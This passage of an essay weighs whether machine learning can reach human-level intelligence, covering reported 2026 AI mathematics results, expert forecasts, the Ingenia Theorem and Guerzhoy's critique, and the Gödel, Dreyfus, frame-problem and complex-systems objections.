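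A better objection to Chen and colleagues is that meeting their tiers does not show that a system meets their definition. Medals and examinations cover a small part of "almost all" cognitive tasks, and Chollet's warning about giving human tests to machines applies to them. Chen and colleagues also consider instant learning an excessive demand, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues treat storing new long-term memories as one of ten basic abilities. Much of the disagreement is about whether general intelligence requires this kind of learning. On either view, the systems concerned are language models with further training on feedback, so the comment supports the second reading, that learning of any kind is enough, but not the claim that text prediction alone is enough.

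### The mathematics of 2026

Since the *Nature* comment, the evidence for the top tier has changed, at least in mathematics. In May an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Over the summer the company's Astra model solved ten more problems that had seen little or no progress for at least a decade, using about $2,000 of computing. According to Mint's *OpenAI's unreleased Astra AI solves 10 maths problems researchers couldn't crack*, Astra produced the mathematical arguments. People then used the same model to prepare the papers and checked the proofs in Lean, a programming language with its own proof checker.

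In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, with a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars' worth of computing. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it released 372 groups of results from an internal model that had been given about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems posed, and another 27% as solutions of special cases (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). Each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

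Nearly all of these results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. That makes them the best available evidence of what a learned model can do by itself. However, people chose the problems, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so it is hard to judge how much the wording helped. The model solved 6% of 4,000 open problems, which would make a human mathematician the greatest in history, but it failed to solve the great majority of them.

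On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. He made the proof with the company's model Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities ran it through several independent checkers and certified it within a day. Alpöge says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics.

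This is evidence for the widest reading. A person supplied direction, and nobody could trust a proof of that length without a hand-built checker. But the checker doesn't deserve credit for the discovery, because it cannot propose good arguments, only reject bad ones.

Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) that OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, used many things that people had already toyed with but never put together. His first impression of the proof of the full hypothesis was that it was "completely different". If that impression holds up, it will be hard to describe these systems as merely recombining what they have read.

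Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that such ability does not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so that models could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding. This possibility deserves to be taken seriously because reinforcement learning works best when clear feedback is plentiful and easy to get, as it is in mathematics. Planning a wedding yields feedback only once, late in the process, and people may disagree about how well it went.

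### Research tasks completed without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

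Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the gain may reflect which tasks researchers chose to hand over. Researchers who have learned what agents do well will give them more of those tasks, and the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. The figures also cover only tasks that someone has already separated out and described, and that preparation is a large part of research. For GPT-6 Astra, pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

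These agents are learned models inside scaffolding, and people choose their tasks and check their results. They support the widest reading, but even on that reading they fall short of human-level research. Still, both rates at least doubled in seven months.

### What experts expected

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, in which 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates all the results above, but whether they refute the majority view depends on what "current approaches" included. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, attributes progress to pre-training, reinforcement learning, more computation while a model is answering, and scaffolding. A respondent who was thinking only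 of bigger pre-training runs could fairly say that the field also did other things.

Forecasts with dates and numbers are easier to score. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem of Millennium Prize standing. AI solved one in 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. They reached 94% by September. By his count, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most, AI researchers did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

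Todd is scoring some of his own predictions, and he mostly uses measures that favor AI, such as benchmarks and revenue. The results are still good evidence that experts who doubt learning have recently misjudged how fast it would progress, so their doubts about how far it will go deserve less deference than they once did. But most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

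## The claimed proof that human-like behaviour cannot feasibly be learned

A mathematical proof could settle how far learning can go, which forecasts and surveys leave open. In 2024, van Rooij and colleagues published what they regard as such a proof in *Computational Brain & Behavior*. They conclude that anything engineers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". They call the result the Ingenia Theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who tries to produce human-like behaviour through machine learning under ideal conditions.

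### Dr. Ingenia's task

Dr. Ingenia can repeatedly draw examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, such as a greeting and a reply. The engineer can train on these examples with any method and wants a program that behaves roughly as people do. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. In the formal version, the engineer gets a number K and a way of drawing examples from a distribution D. The task is to find a program A, no longer than K, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies this condition:

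Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation, written as a string of n bits. The number n measures how complex the situations are, and there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible strings.
- K is the greatest length the program may have. It stands for the computer memory available.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> contains those that a person might show in situation s. The vertical bars mean the number of members, so |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| is the success rate of picking a behaviour at random.
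- Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] is the probability that the program responds as a person might, when the situation comes from D.
- ε(n), epsilon, is the margin by which the program has to beat random choice.
- δ(n), delta, is the probability that the training method produces such a program at all, since an unlucky draw of examples could spoil it.

Both ε and δ can be small as long as they are "non-negligible", meaning they stay above 1/n<sup>d</sup>, for some fixed power d, once n is large. For 100-bit situations and d = 1, this threshold is 1%. If 20 of the 1,000 possible behaviours in each situation were human-like, random choice would succeed 2% of the time. Dr. Ingenia would then need only a method that, once in a hundred attempts, produced a program with a 3% success rate.

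Van Rooij and colleagues set this low standard deliberately. They make the imaginary task as easy as they can to get a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one. Dr. Ingenia gets unbiased samples, data without errors, a free choice of method, and a guarantee that a program meeting the standard exists. Real engineers mostly train on text and images from the internet, without knowing exactly which situation prompted which behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if even Dr. Ingenia's problem is intractable, the real engineers' problem must be harder still.

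### How the proof works

The proof relies on an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection with human thought. Someone supplies a source of examples, each pairing a string of n bits with a single bit that is the right answer. They also supply a number k and promise that one of two statements is true:

1. There is an efficient program, of length at most k, that always gives the right answer.
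2. No program of length at most k, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 2<sup>−m</sup>, where m is n raised to some constant power between 0 and 1. For n = 100 and a power of 0.9, the amount above 1/2 is about 10<sup>−19</sup>.

The problem is to decide which statement is true. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that this problem is NP-hard, even though it may seem easy to tell a perfect program from no useful program at all. He showed how to convert any problem in NP into a case of this one, quickly and with the help of random choices, so a fast method for this problem would solve every problem in NP quickly.

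Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give M its examples as if they were human behaviour. The bit strings are the situations, K equals k, and the two possible answers are the behaviours. Only one answer is right each time, so chance is 50%.
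3. Run M many times, because it may succeed only rarely. If δ is 1%, the probability that 500 runs all fail is less than 1%.
4. Test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the one with the best score. If ε is one percentage point, 400,000 fresh examples are plenty to tell a program that is right 51% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time.
5. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

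This procedure would almost always answer correctly. If a perfect program exists, M will eventually find one that beats chance. If no program of the permitted length beats chance, M cannot find one. Every step takes polynomial time, so M would make Perfect-vs-Chance tractable. That contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such M exists.

The contradiction depends on an unproved assumption, that NP is not contained in BPP. A problem is in BPP (bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time) if a program that makes random choices can solve it in polynomial time and get each answer right with probability at least two-thirds. Two-thirds is enough because the program can be run repeatedly, and the majority answer from 101 runs is wrong less than once in a thousand times. The procedure above draws random examples, so a fast learner would put an NP-hard problem in BPP, and therefore every problem in NP.

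Most computer scientists think that NP is not contained in BPP, but nobody has proved it. This assumption is at least as strong as the better-known P ≠ NP, because BPP includes every problem in P, the class that ordinary programs can solve in polynomial time. Strictly speaking, the theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable unless NP is contained in BPP. Such assumptions are normal in the field, and other parts of the argument are weaker.

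### Guerzhoy's objection

According to Guerzhoy, the error is that the meaning of D changes. In the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in step 2 of the proof it is any distribution from which a computer can draw examples quickly. A method could learn very well from human behaviour and still fail completely on the bit strings in Perfect-vs-Chance. Such a method would produce no contradiction in step 2, so the proof does not rule it out.

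The proof's appendix avoids this gap by requiring M to work "regardless of the distribution". Guerzhoy agrees that the proof can then succeed. However, M must now be able to learn any efficiently computable pattern, which is much more than imitating people requires. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some of these patterns are unlearnable.

To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof uses no fact about people, so if it were valid, it would also prove that no program can feasibly learn to label these pictures, yet a neural network learned to do so in 2012. Guerzhoy allows the remote possibility that ImageNet really was intractable and the engineers succeeded anyway, so he adds a task that is certainly easy, sorting images by whether their average brightness is above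 or below the middle of the scale.

The brightness example also shows that the difficulty of learning depends far more on the structure of the rule than on the number of possible situations. Strings of 100 bits allow about 10<sup>30</sup> situations, and a training set could include only a minute fraction of them. But suppose the right answer comes from a linear rule, which gives each bit a weight, adds up the weights of the bits that are 1, and answers "yes" if the total passes a threshold. The learner then has only about a hundred numbers to estimate. With 10,000 random examples, an ordinary learning program would get roughly 99% of new cases right, even though it had seen almost none of them before.

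Nothing in the formal problem represents the breadth of a task, so the proof cannot be defended by pointing out that sorting photographs is narrow while human behaviour covers an unlimited range of situations. The problem contains a length n, a source of examples and a limit on program size, and a narrow task can have the same values of these as a broad one. Van Rooij and colleagues do say that the problem may be solvable when situations are trivially simple, and that the computation needed explodes as n grows. But n is not small for photographs, since one of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet programs, takes up about 1.2 million bits. The breadth of human thought might well make it hard to learn, but showing this would need a separate argument.

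Van Rooij has also stressed that the proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample quickly, which excludes some of the strangest cases. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction still allows much that no person would ever do. It doesn't rule out strings of ungrammatical nonsense or chess moves that break the rules.

### What the hard cases look like

Hirahara's construction illustrates how different these distributions can be from human behaviour. He starts with a formula that contains only ANDs and ORs, and the puzzle is to make it true by switching on as few variables as possible. For "(a or b) and (b or c)", switching on b is enough. He gives each variable a long random key. Every example hides a secret bit, split into pieces and locked with the keys. A program can recover the secret only if it contains the keys of a set of variables that makes the formula true. A short program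 has room for only a few keys, so it can succeed only if a few variables are enough, and finding out whether they are is NP-hard.

These cases are hard because of the limit on program length. When a perfect short program exists, it computes a parity, meaning it checks whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd. For 100-bit strings, the unknowns are whether each of the 100 positions counts. Each example gives one equation, and about 110 random examples will nearly always determine the answer. A computer can solve the equations in an instant by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for simultaneous equations. Hirahara himself remarks that finding a rule that fits his examples is easy in this way, but it is hard to decide whether a much shorter program could also fit them.

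A parity rule on n-bit inputs takes only about n bits of memory, so Dr. Ingenia could store the rule and get every answer right with slightly more than n bits to spare. In Hirahara's hard cases, K must therefore be smaller than n, as though a program had to be shorter than the description of a single situation. Today's large language models are many thousands of times longer than the longest text they can take in. Van Rooij and colleagues comment that buying more memory only gives the engineer a larger K, but in these cases a larger K removes the difficulty.

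### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-hardness is a claim about the worst case. If the usual assumptions hold, no fast method solves every case of an NP-hard problem, but many cases may still be easy, including all the ones that anybody cares about. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard. Yet the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports an exact solution for 85,900 places and, by 2007, a tour of about 1.9 million cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Logistics companies routinely solve smaller versions.

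Satisfiability, or SAT, is a similar example. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables meets a list of conditions. It is NP-hard in general, but programs called SAT solvers routinely handle engineering problems with millions of conditions. If every condition involves at most two variables, a fast method always works. Guerzhoy compares the Ingenia Theorem to declaring one particular SAT problem intractable because SAT as a whole is NP-hard, without checking what kind of SAT problem it is.

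*Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes recent advances in computing as delivering most of the practical benefits that people once expected only from a proof that P = NP, while leaving cryptographic codes unbroken.

Engineers often get around NP-hardness by accepting an approximate answer or a method that sometimes fails, but neither helps Dr. Ingenia, because the Ingenia Theorem already allows for both. A route that is correct to within 0.05% is therefore not a counterexample to anything van Rooij and colleagues prove. Dr. Ingenia could still specialise, using a method that suits the cases that come up and ignoring the rest. If human behaviour is one of the easier distributions, a specialised learner could succeed even though no universal learner exists.

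Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that human behaviour is one of the hard distributions, though he does not claim to have shown that it is one of the easier ones. For the same reason, he denies that they have found a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. They made the task easier by giving Dr. Ingenia perfect data, but they may also have made it harder by requiring the method to cope with every distribution. Nobody has shown that the two changes together leave the task no harder than the original.

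### Could someone repair the proof?

A repaired proof would have to use facts about human behaviour. This would require a mathematical description of the distribution of human behaviour, which nobody knows how to give. Showing that this distribution is "almost arbitrary" would also work, but Guerzhoy thinks it is plainly very structured. For instance, people's chess moves depend partly on the rules of the game.

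A defender would do better to look for a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues hold that people can, in principle, carry out any computation with pen and paper that a computer can. If so, human behaviour includes working through ciphers by hand. A good cipher is designed so that nobody can predict its output from examples, and a learner that had to do so would fail.

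Guerzhoy replies that it is far from obvious that people carry out arbitrary algorithms. They mostly follow known algorithms or close variants, and the training data may include instructions for these too. If the data include the person's written working, the learner can study each small step. If the data leave out both the working and the secret key, prediction becomes impossible, but Guerzhoy considers this an unnatural problem. A person who saw only the coded messages could not predict the next one either, so a program that failed to do so would not fall short of human ability.

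Inductive bias is a further barrier to the proof. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method is better than every other when averaged over all possible problems, but for any particular computable pattern, some method does well. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole picture, suit photographs, and this helped make ImageNet learnable. Some method may suit human behaviour similarly well. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find it, but no theorem rules out such a method, as a proof that learning must fail would need to do.

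### A dilemma about human origins

Guerzhoy (2026) makes a different kind of argument against claims of intractability. Suppose that human beings are physical systems produced by physical processes on Earth, and that producing creatures with human-level language is intractable if P ≠ NP. Then either P = NP or human beings are the result of an exponentially unlikely accident. He considers the accident much harder to believe than P = NP, which a minority of computer scientists already take seriously.

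The objection from evolution only partly works against van Rooij and colleagues. Their theorem concerns learning from samples of human behaviour, and evolution had no humans to copy. But they also let Dr. Ingenia use any present or future means of producing the system, which would seem to include simulating evolution. Even so, their formal problem requires success on every distribution, which evolution never had to achieve.

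The dilemma also has a weakness that Guerzhoy criticises in his opponents. Intractability describes how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, so it implies nothing definite about a single case of a fixed size. Evolution produced one kind of human brain through a vast amount of trial and error over billions of years. That could have happened without astonishing luck even if the general problem of producing intelligent creatures were NP-hard. A simpler way out of the dilemma than doubting P ≠ NP is to doubt that producing human-level creatures was intractable.

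### The claim restated in 2026

Guerzhoy's rebuttal appeared as a preprint in 2024, and he lists it as a 2026 publication in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. Van Rooij and her co-authors do not seem to have published a direct reply. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), van Rooij and Guest repeated the result as established, without citing Guerzhoy. The paper warns psychologists against replacing human participants with AI and predicts that the sun will die before machine learning produces general human-level intelligence. Radboud University's press release, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, quotes van Rooij as saying that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition".

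A preprint of the paper stated that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human thought and behaviour reliably. The published version changes this to "cannot realistically" and limits the claim to approximating them across all domains. Both versions acknowledge that AI systems can perform like people on particular tasks. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with the theorem, because the proof would apply equally to a particular task and to human behaviour as a whole.

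Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that existing AI systems must fail to meet even the low standard in the theorem, because engineers produced them in a feasible amount of time. On their view, these systems may seem human-like, but only because people haven't tested them hard enough. Many careful tests have indeed found that AI systems make mistakes no person would make. But the theorem's standard is only to beat random choice by a small margin, and a program can make many such mistakes and still do that.

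The chess network of Monroe and colleagues, for example, chose the human's move 57.1% of the time, while a random legal move would match it about 3% of the time. If chess positions made up 1% of all situations and a program containing this network only matched chance in the other 99%, it would still beat chance by about half a percentage point overall. Language models should beat chance by much more, because a random string of letters is almost never a human-like reply.

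Van Rooij and colleagues add that learned systems will be wrong in "exponentially many situations". Such a system could still perform almost perfectly. A program that failed in one in a billion of the 10<sup>30</sup> situations in the 100-bit example would be wrong in 10<sup>21</sup> of them, and hardly anyone would ever see it make a mistake.

None of this contradicts the theorem, which concerns what happens as n increases without limit. A test of one system on situations of one size could not refute it. For the same reason, nobody can use the theorem to show that a particular system has failed, because that takes evidence about the system.

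### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 the theory behind claims like the one about the sun changed. For decades many computer scientists had accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition involves three variables. According to the hypothesis, any method that solves every case with n variables needs a number of steps that grows like 2<sup>cn</sup>, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's AI refuted it in work released on 26 October, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). According to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), the work included a proof checked in Lean, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026),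 and reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

The expression 2^o(n) in Anthropic's title means that the method takes subexponential time, so the exponent grows more slowly than n. For example, with 10,000 variables, a method that took 2<sup>√n</sup> steps would need about 10<sup>30</sup> steps, while one that took 2<sup>n</sup> would need about 10<sup>3,010</sup>. The number of steps in the faster method would still grow faster than any polynomial. So the refutation does not show that P = NP, which The New York Times also describes as an open question, and 3-SAT is still NP-hard.

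The Ingenia Theorem still stands because it never depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Hirahara's proof starts from NP-hardness, and his paper mentions the hypothesis only when describing other people's results. The assumption that NP is not contained in BPP also still stands. It is weaker than the hypothesis because it rules out only polynomial-time methods, not every subexponential one. But one reason to believe it is that many clever people have failed to find a fast method, and that was also a reason to believe the hypothesis.

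The step from "intractable" to astronomically long running times has lost support. NP-hardness together with the BPP assumption implies only that the worst-case running time grows faster than every polynomial. Some functions that grow this way are still manageable at realistic sizes, such as n raised to the power log log n. With logarithms to base 2 and n = 1,000, it comes to about 9 billion steps, which a laptop can do in a few seconds. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the usual reason for expecting much longer times. Without it, even the hardest cases of AI-by-Learning are not guaranteed to take exponential time. The theorem never gave a figure for learning human behaviour, so the comparison with the life of the sun had no mathematical basis even before October.

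### What the theorem does prove

If D can be any distribution that is quick to sample, the theorem is sound, given its assumption that NP is not contained in BPP. It rules out an efficient universal learner, meaning a fast method that works on every such distribution and, whenever a program of the permitted length fits the examples perfectly, finds one that does noticeably better than chance.

Leslie Valiant, who founded the theory of learnability, had already observed in 1984 that if secure cryptography exists, some patterns are unlearnable. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) explains how this follows from the definition of a pseudorandom function. Such a function is easy to compute with its secret key, but no efficient program without the key can tell its outputs from coin tosses. An efficient learner that could predict the outputs could also tell them from coin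 tosses, so no such learner can exist. This result assumes more than Hirahara's, but it applies even to learners that may produce programs much longer than the hidden one.

The theorem is a good answer to the claim that enough data and computing power will let a machine learn anything. It also does not support the idea that human-level AI is inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that it is. But training a language model requires only a learner whose assumptions suit what people say and do, not a universal learner. Children acquire a great deal of human behaviour within a few years, partly by watching and listening to others, so at least one kind of learner has assumptions that suit it well enough.

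## Arguments against any computer program reaching human-level thought

Van Rooij and colleagues assume, at least for argument's sake, that human thought is a kind of computation. Other critics reject that assumption, or accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics but deny that anyone could engineer a program to match it. If they are right, no method of producing a program will reach human-level thought, whether it uses machine learning or rules written by hand.

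### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. A system is consistent if it never yields both a statement and its denial. For any consistent system S that covers simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence G that amounts to "S cannot prove this sentence". If S could prove G, it could also check that proof and so prove that G is provable, which contradicts G. A consistent S therefore cannot prove G, and since this is what G states, G is true.

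Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, turned this into an argument about people:

1. A computer program that produces truths of arithmetic amounts to a formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, it cannot prove its own sentence G.
3. A human being can see that G is true.
4. So no program is an adequate model of the human mind.

The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, and suggested that the brain relies on physical processes that no computer can simulate.

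The trouble is in the third step. A person can see only that *if* S is consistent, then G is true, and S can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that S is consistent. Most mathematicians feel sure that a short list of axioms about whole numbers is consistent. But the S in Lucas's argument has to match everything a human mathematician can do, so it would be an enormous program, and nobody could tell by looking at it that it never contradicts itself. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if people were such systems, they could not prove theirs either.

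Even expert logicians can misjudge whether axioms are consistent. Gottlob Frege published axioms for arithmetic that he considered plain truths of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them. According to Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism*, Penrose replies that people can correct their errors by reflecting on them. But programs can also make mistakes and correct them. Gödel's theorem limits only programs that never contradict themselves, and language models are not such programs, since they sometimes make arithmetic errors. Turing remarked in 1947 that such theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that makes no claim to be infallible.

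Lucas later described his argument as a schema for refuting any proposed machine, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. He still needs to know that the machine is consistent. There are also true sentences that a person cannot consistently assert. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley pointed out in 1962 that Lucas cannot consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", although everybody else can see that it is true.

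Gödel drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture. According to the mathematician Roman Kossak, Gödel argued that either no algorithm can capture the human mathematical mind or some mathematical problems can never be solved by anyone, and he saw no way to prove either claim on its own. The essay from Against Professional Philosophy opposes the idea that the mind is a computer, but it concedes that the full argument depends on strong assumptions about an ideal mathematician.

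Even with those assumptions, the argument would show very little about human-level performance. Each program would miss at least one truth that an ideal mathematician could reach, but real mathematicians miss nearly all such truths. Penrose's version concerns claims that a particular computation never stops. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to such a claim, and Alpöge proved it with Claude in November 2026. This is consistent with Penrose's conclusion that some such truths are out of a program's reach, but it shows how little that conclusion limits what programs can do in practice.

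### Dreyfus and bodily skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that most human intelligence depends on know-how that the body acquires by practice. For example, a cyclist who begins to fall to the right steers to the right, but most cyclists don't know that they do this, and telling a beginner the rule helps very little. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), the third edition of his 1972 book, Dreyfus argued that skilled people use such know-how to respond directly to a situation. Experts may state rules afterwards, but they do not consult them while acting. On this view, programs that work by applying explicit rules to explicit descriptions cannot have this kind of skill.

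Dreyfus and his brother Stuart tested the idea that strong chess players mostly see good moves rather than work them out. They had Julio Kaplan, an international master, add up numbers he heard at about one a second while playing a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own, although the adding must have taken up most of his capacity for deliberate reasoning. The result fits Dreyfus's view, though it comes from only one player.

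Dreyfus's criticism of the AI of 1972 has held up well. Researchers then were trying to write down the rules of common sense and did not get very far. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* agrees with Dreyfus on this point.

The argument that know-how cannot be reduced to rules is much weaker against learned systems. A neural network does follow rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not for riding a bicycle or using a bishop. Nobody can read a rule of play from the weights of Monroe and colleagues' chess network, so its skill is much closer to know-how than to a rule book.

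Dreyfus accepted that his objection to rule-based programs does not apply to neural networks. He doubted that networks would generalise as people do, because he thought people's sense of which situations are alike comes from having a human body, needs and upbringing. This claim about inductive bias may be true, and it would matter a good deal for a learner that has only text, but it does not rule out every program, since a robot can have a body and learn by using it. Experiments are needed to find out how much of the human sense of similarity a system needs, and how much it can learn from what people write.

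### The frame problem

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty in programming robots with logic. A robot that moves a box to another room must be able to infer that the walls have not changed color. With 100 facts and 20 possible actions, the programmer has to state for nearly all 2,000 combinations that the action does not change the fact. This original version of the frame problem has a fairly good solution, which is to have the robot assume that nothing changes without a known cause.

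Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who had long defended the view that thinking is computation, argued in 2000 that the general problem of finding relevant beliefs limits this view. Almost any belief might be relevant when people decide what to do. Suppose that Maria is choosing a restaurant for dinner with Tom. She believes that Tom is on crutches, that a certain restaurant is on the third floor, and that the lift in the building is broken. She has to combine all three beliefs to rule the restaurant out, because no one or two of them would be enough.

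Fodor concluded that the part of human thought that finds relevant beliefs probably does not work as a program does, because people find them quickly. A program responds only to the local form of its symbols, so he thought it would have to search through groups of beliefs to find the relevant ones. A person with 1,000 beliefs has 499,500 pairs of them, about 166 million groups of three, and about 10<sup>301</sup> groups of all sizes, which is more than any computer could search.

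The best reply is that people do not solve this problem either. Maria may well book the table and remember the lift only when the taxi arrives. Guerzhoy points out that nobody claims people always solve the exact frame problem, so he reads Fodor as arguing that human-level language *may* be intractable. As with the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues, the difficulty of the general problem does not show that the cases that come up are difficult.

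Finding enough relevant information to get by can take little work. If the thought of Tom's crutches brings ten related beliefs to Maria's mind, and each of those brings ten more, she has considered about 110 beliefs, probably including some about stairs and lifts. Most language models do something comparable with a mechanism called attention, which scores how much each earlier fragment of a text matters to a later one. For a text of 1,000 fragments, this takes about half a million comparisons each time the mechanism runs. Later layers of the network can combine what earlier layers have found, so the network can connect three facts without trying every group of three.

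Such shortcuts, like Maria's, sometimes miss what matters. Human-level ability therefore doesn't require being certain of having considered everything, and the frame problem is an objection to programs that need that certainty. Fodor was right that nobody could explain how people pick out what is relevant so well, and the explanation is still incomplete. The practical question is whether a learned system's shortcuts are as good as a person's, especially in situations unlike its training.

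### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), think that Dreyfus was right about rule-based AI but that the case against all AI needs mathematics. They conclude that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general abilities of a crow, let alone those of a person. In simplified form, their argument is:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
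2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. So human-level AI is impossible.

Some critics compare a program with human-level thought to a perpetual motion machine. Smith (2023), in *ChatGPT*, gives the weather and the traffic of Istanbul as examples of systems that are "complex" in a technical sense. The parts of such a system change over time, energy from outside keeps it from settling down, and averages from its past are a poor guide to its future. It is also chaotic, so small errors in measuring it grow quickly. If an error doubles every day, an error of one part in a million is about as large as the quantity itself after 20 days, and measuring a thousand times more accurately delays this by only ten days.

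Landgrebe and Smith use the same reasoning to object to machine learning in particular. At a seminar described in USI's *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence*, Smith explained that training data must vary as much as the data the system will later receive, which he thinks is impossible for human language. He and Landgrebe deny that there is any distribution from which engineers could draw adequate examples of conversation. Their position is more radical than that of van Rooij and colleagues, who assume that Dr. Ingenia has access to such a distribution.

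In a reply titled *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023), a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, disputes most of these steps. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability of mathematical proof. Rapaport answers that human drivers don't have it, and that what matters is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents. People also miss puns and sometimes respond badly in an emergency, so a program built on an imperfect model could do the same and still be human-level.

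Rapaport's other main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no mathematics could ever do this because no known mathematics can. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith claim the same kind of impossibility, but they offer no such proof and rely partly on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

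Simon (2024) argues in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* that a program could have human-level intelligence without copying any particular human, even if nobody can model a particular brain well enough to predict its choices. Similarly, a computer can generate a realistic hurricane even though nobody can predict exactly which houses a real one will hit. Simon also doubts that people are very good at handling complex systems. For example, travelers who don't know whether it will rain next month pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion and make do.

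Landgrebe and Smith have replied to Rapaport that they never demanded perfection. They argue that nobody can model a complex system of this kind accurately enough to be useful, and that nobody knows how even a parrot deals with a situation it has never met. This reply goes too far, because the weather is one of Smith's own examples of a complex system, and airlines use weather forecasts every day, which are good enough for tomorrow though not for next month.

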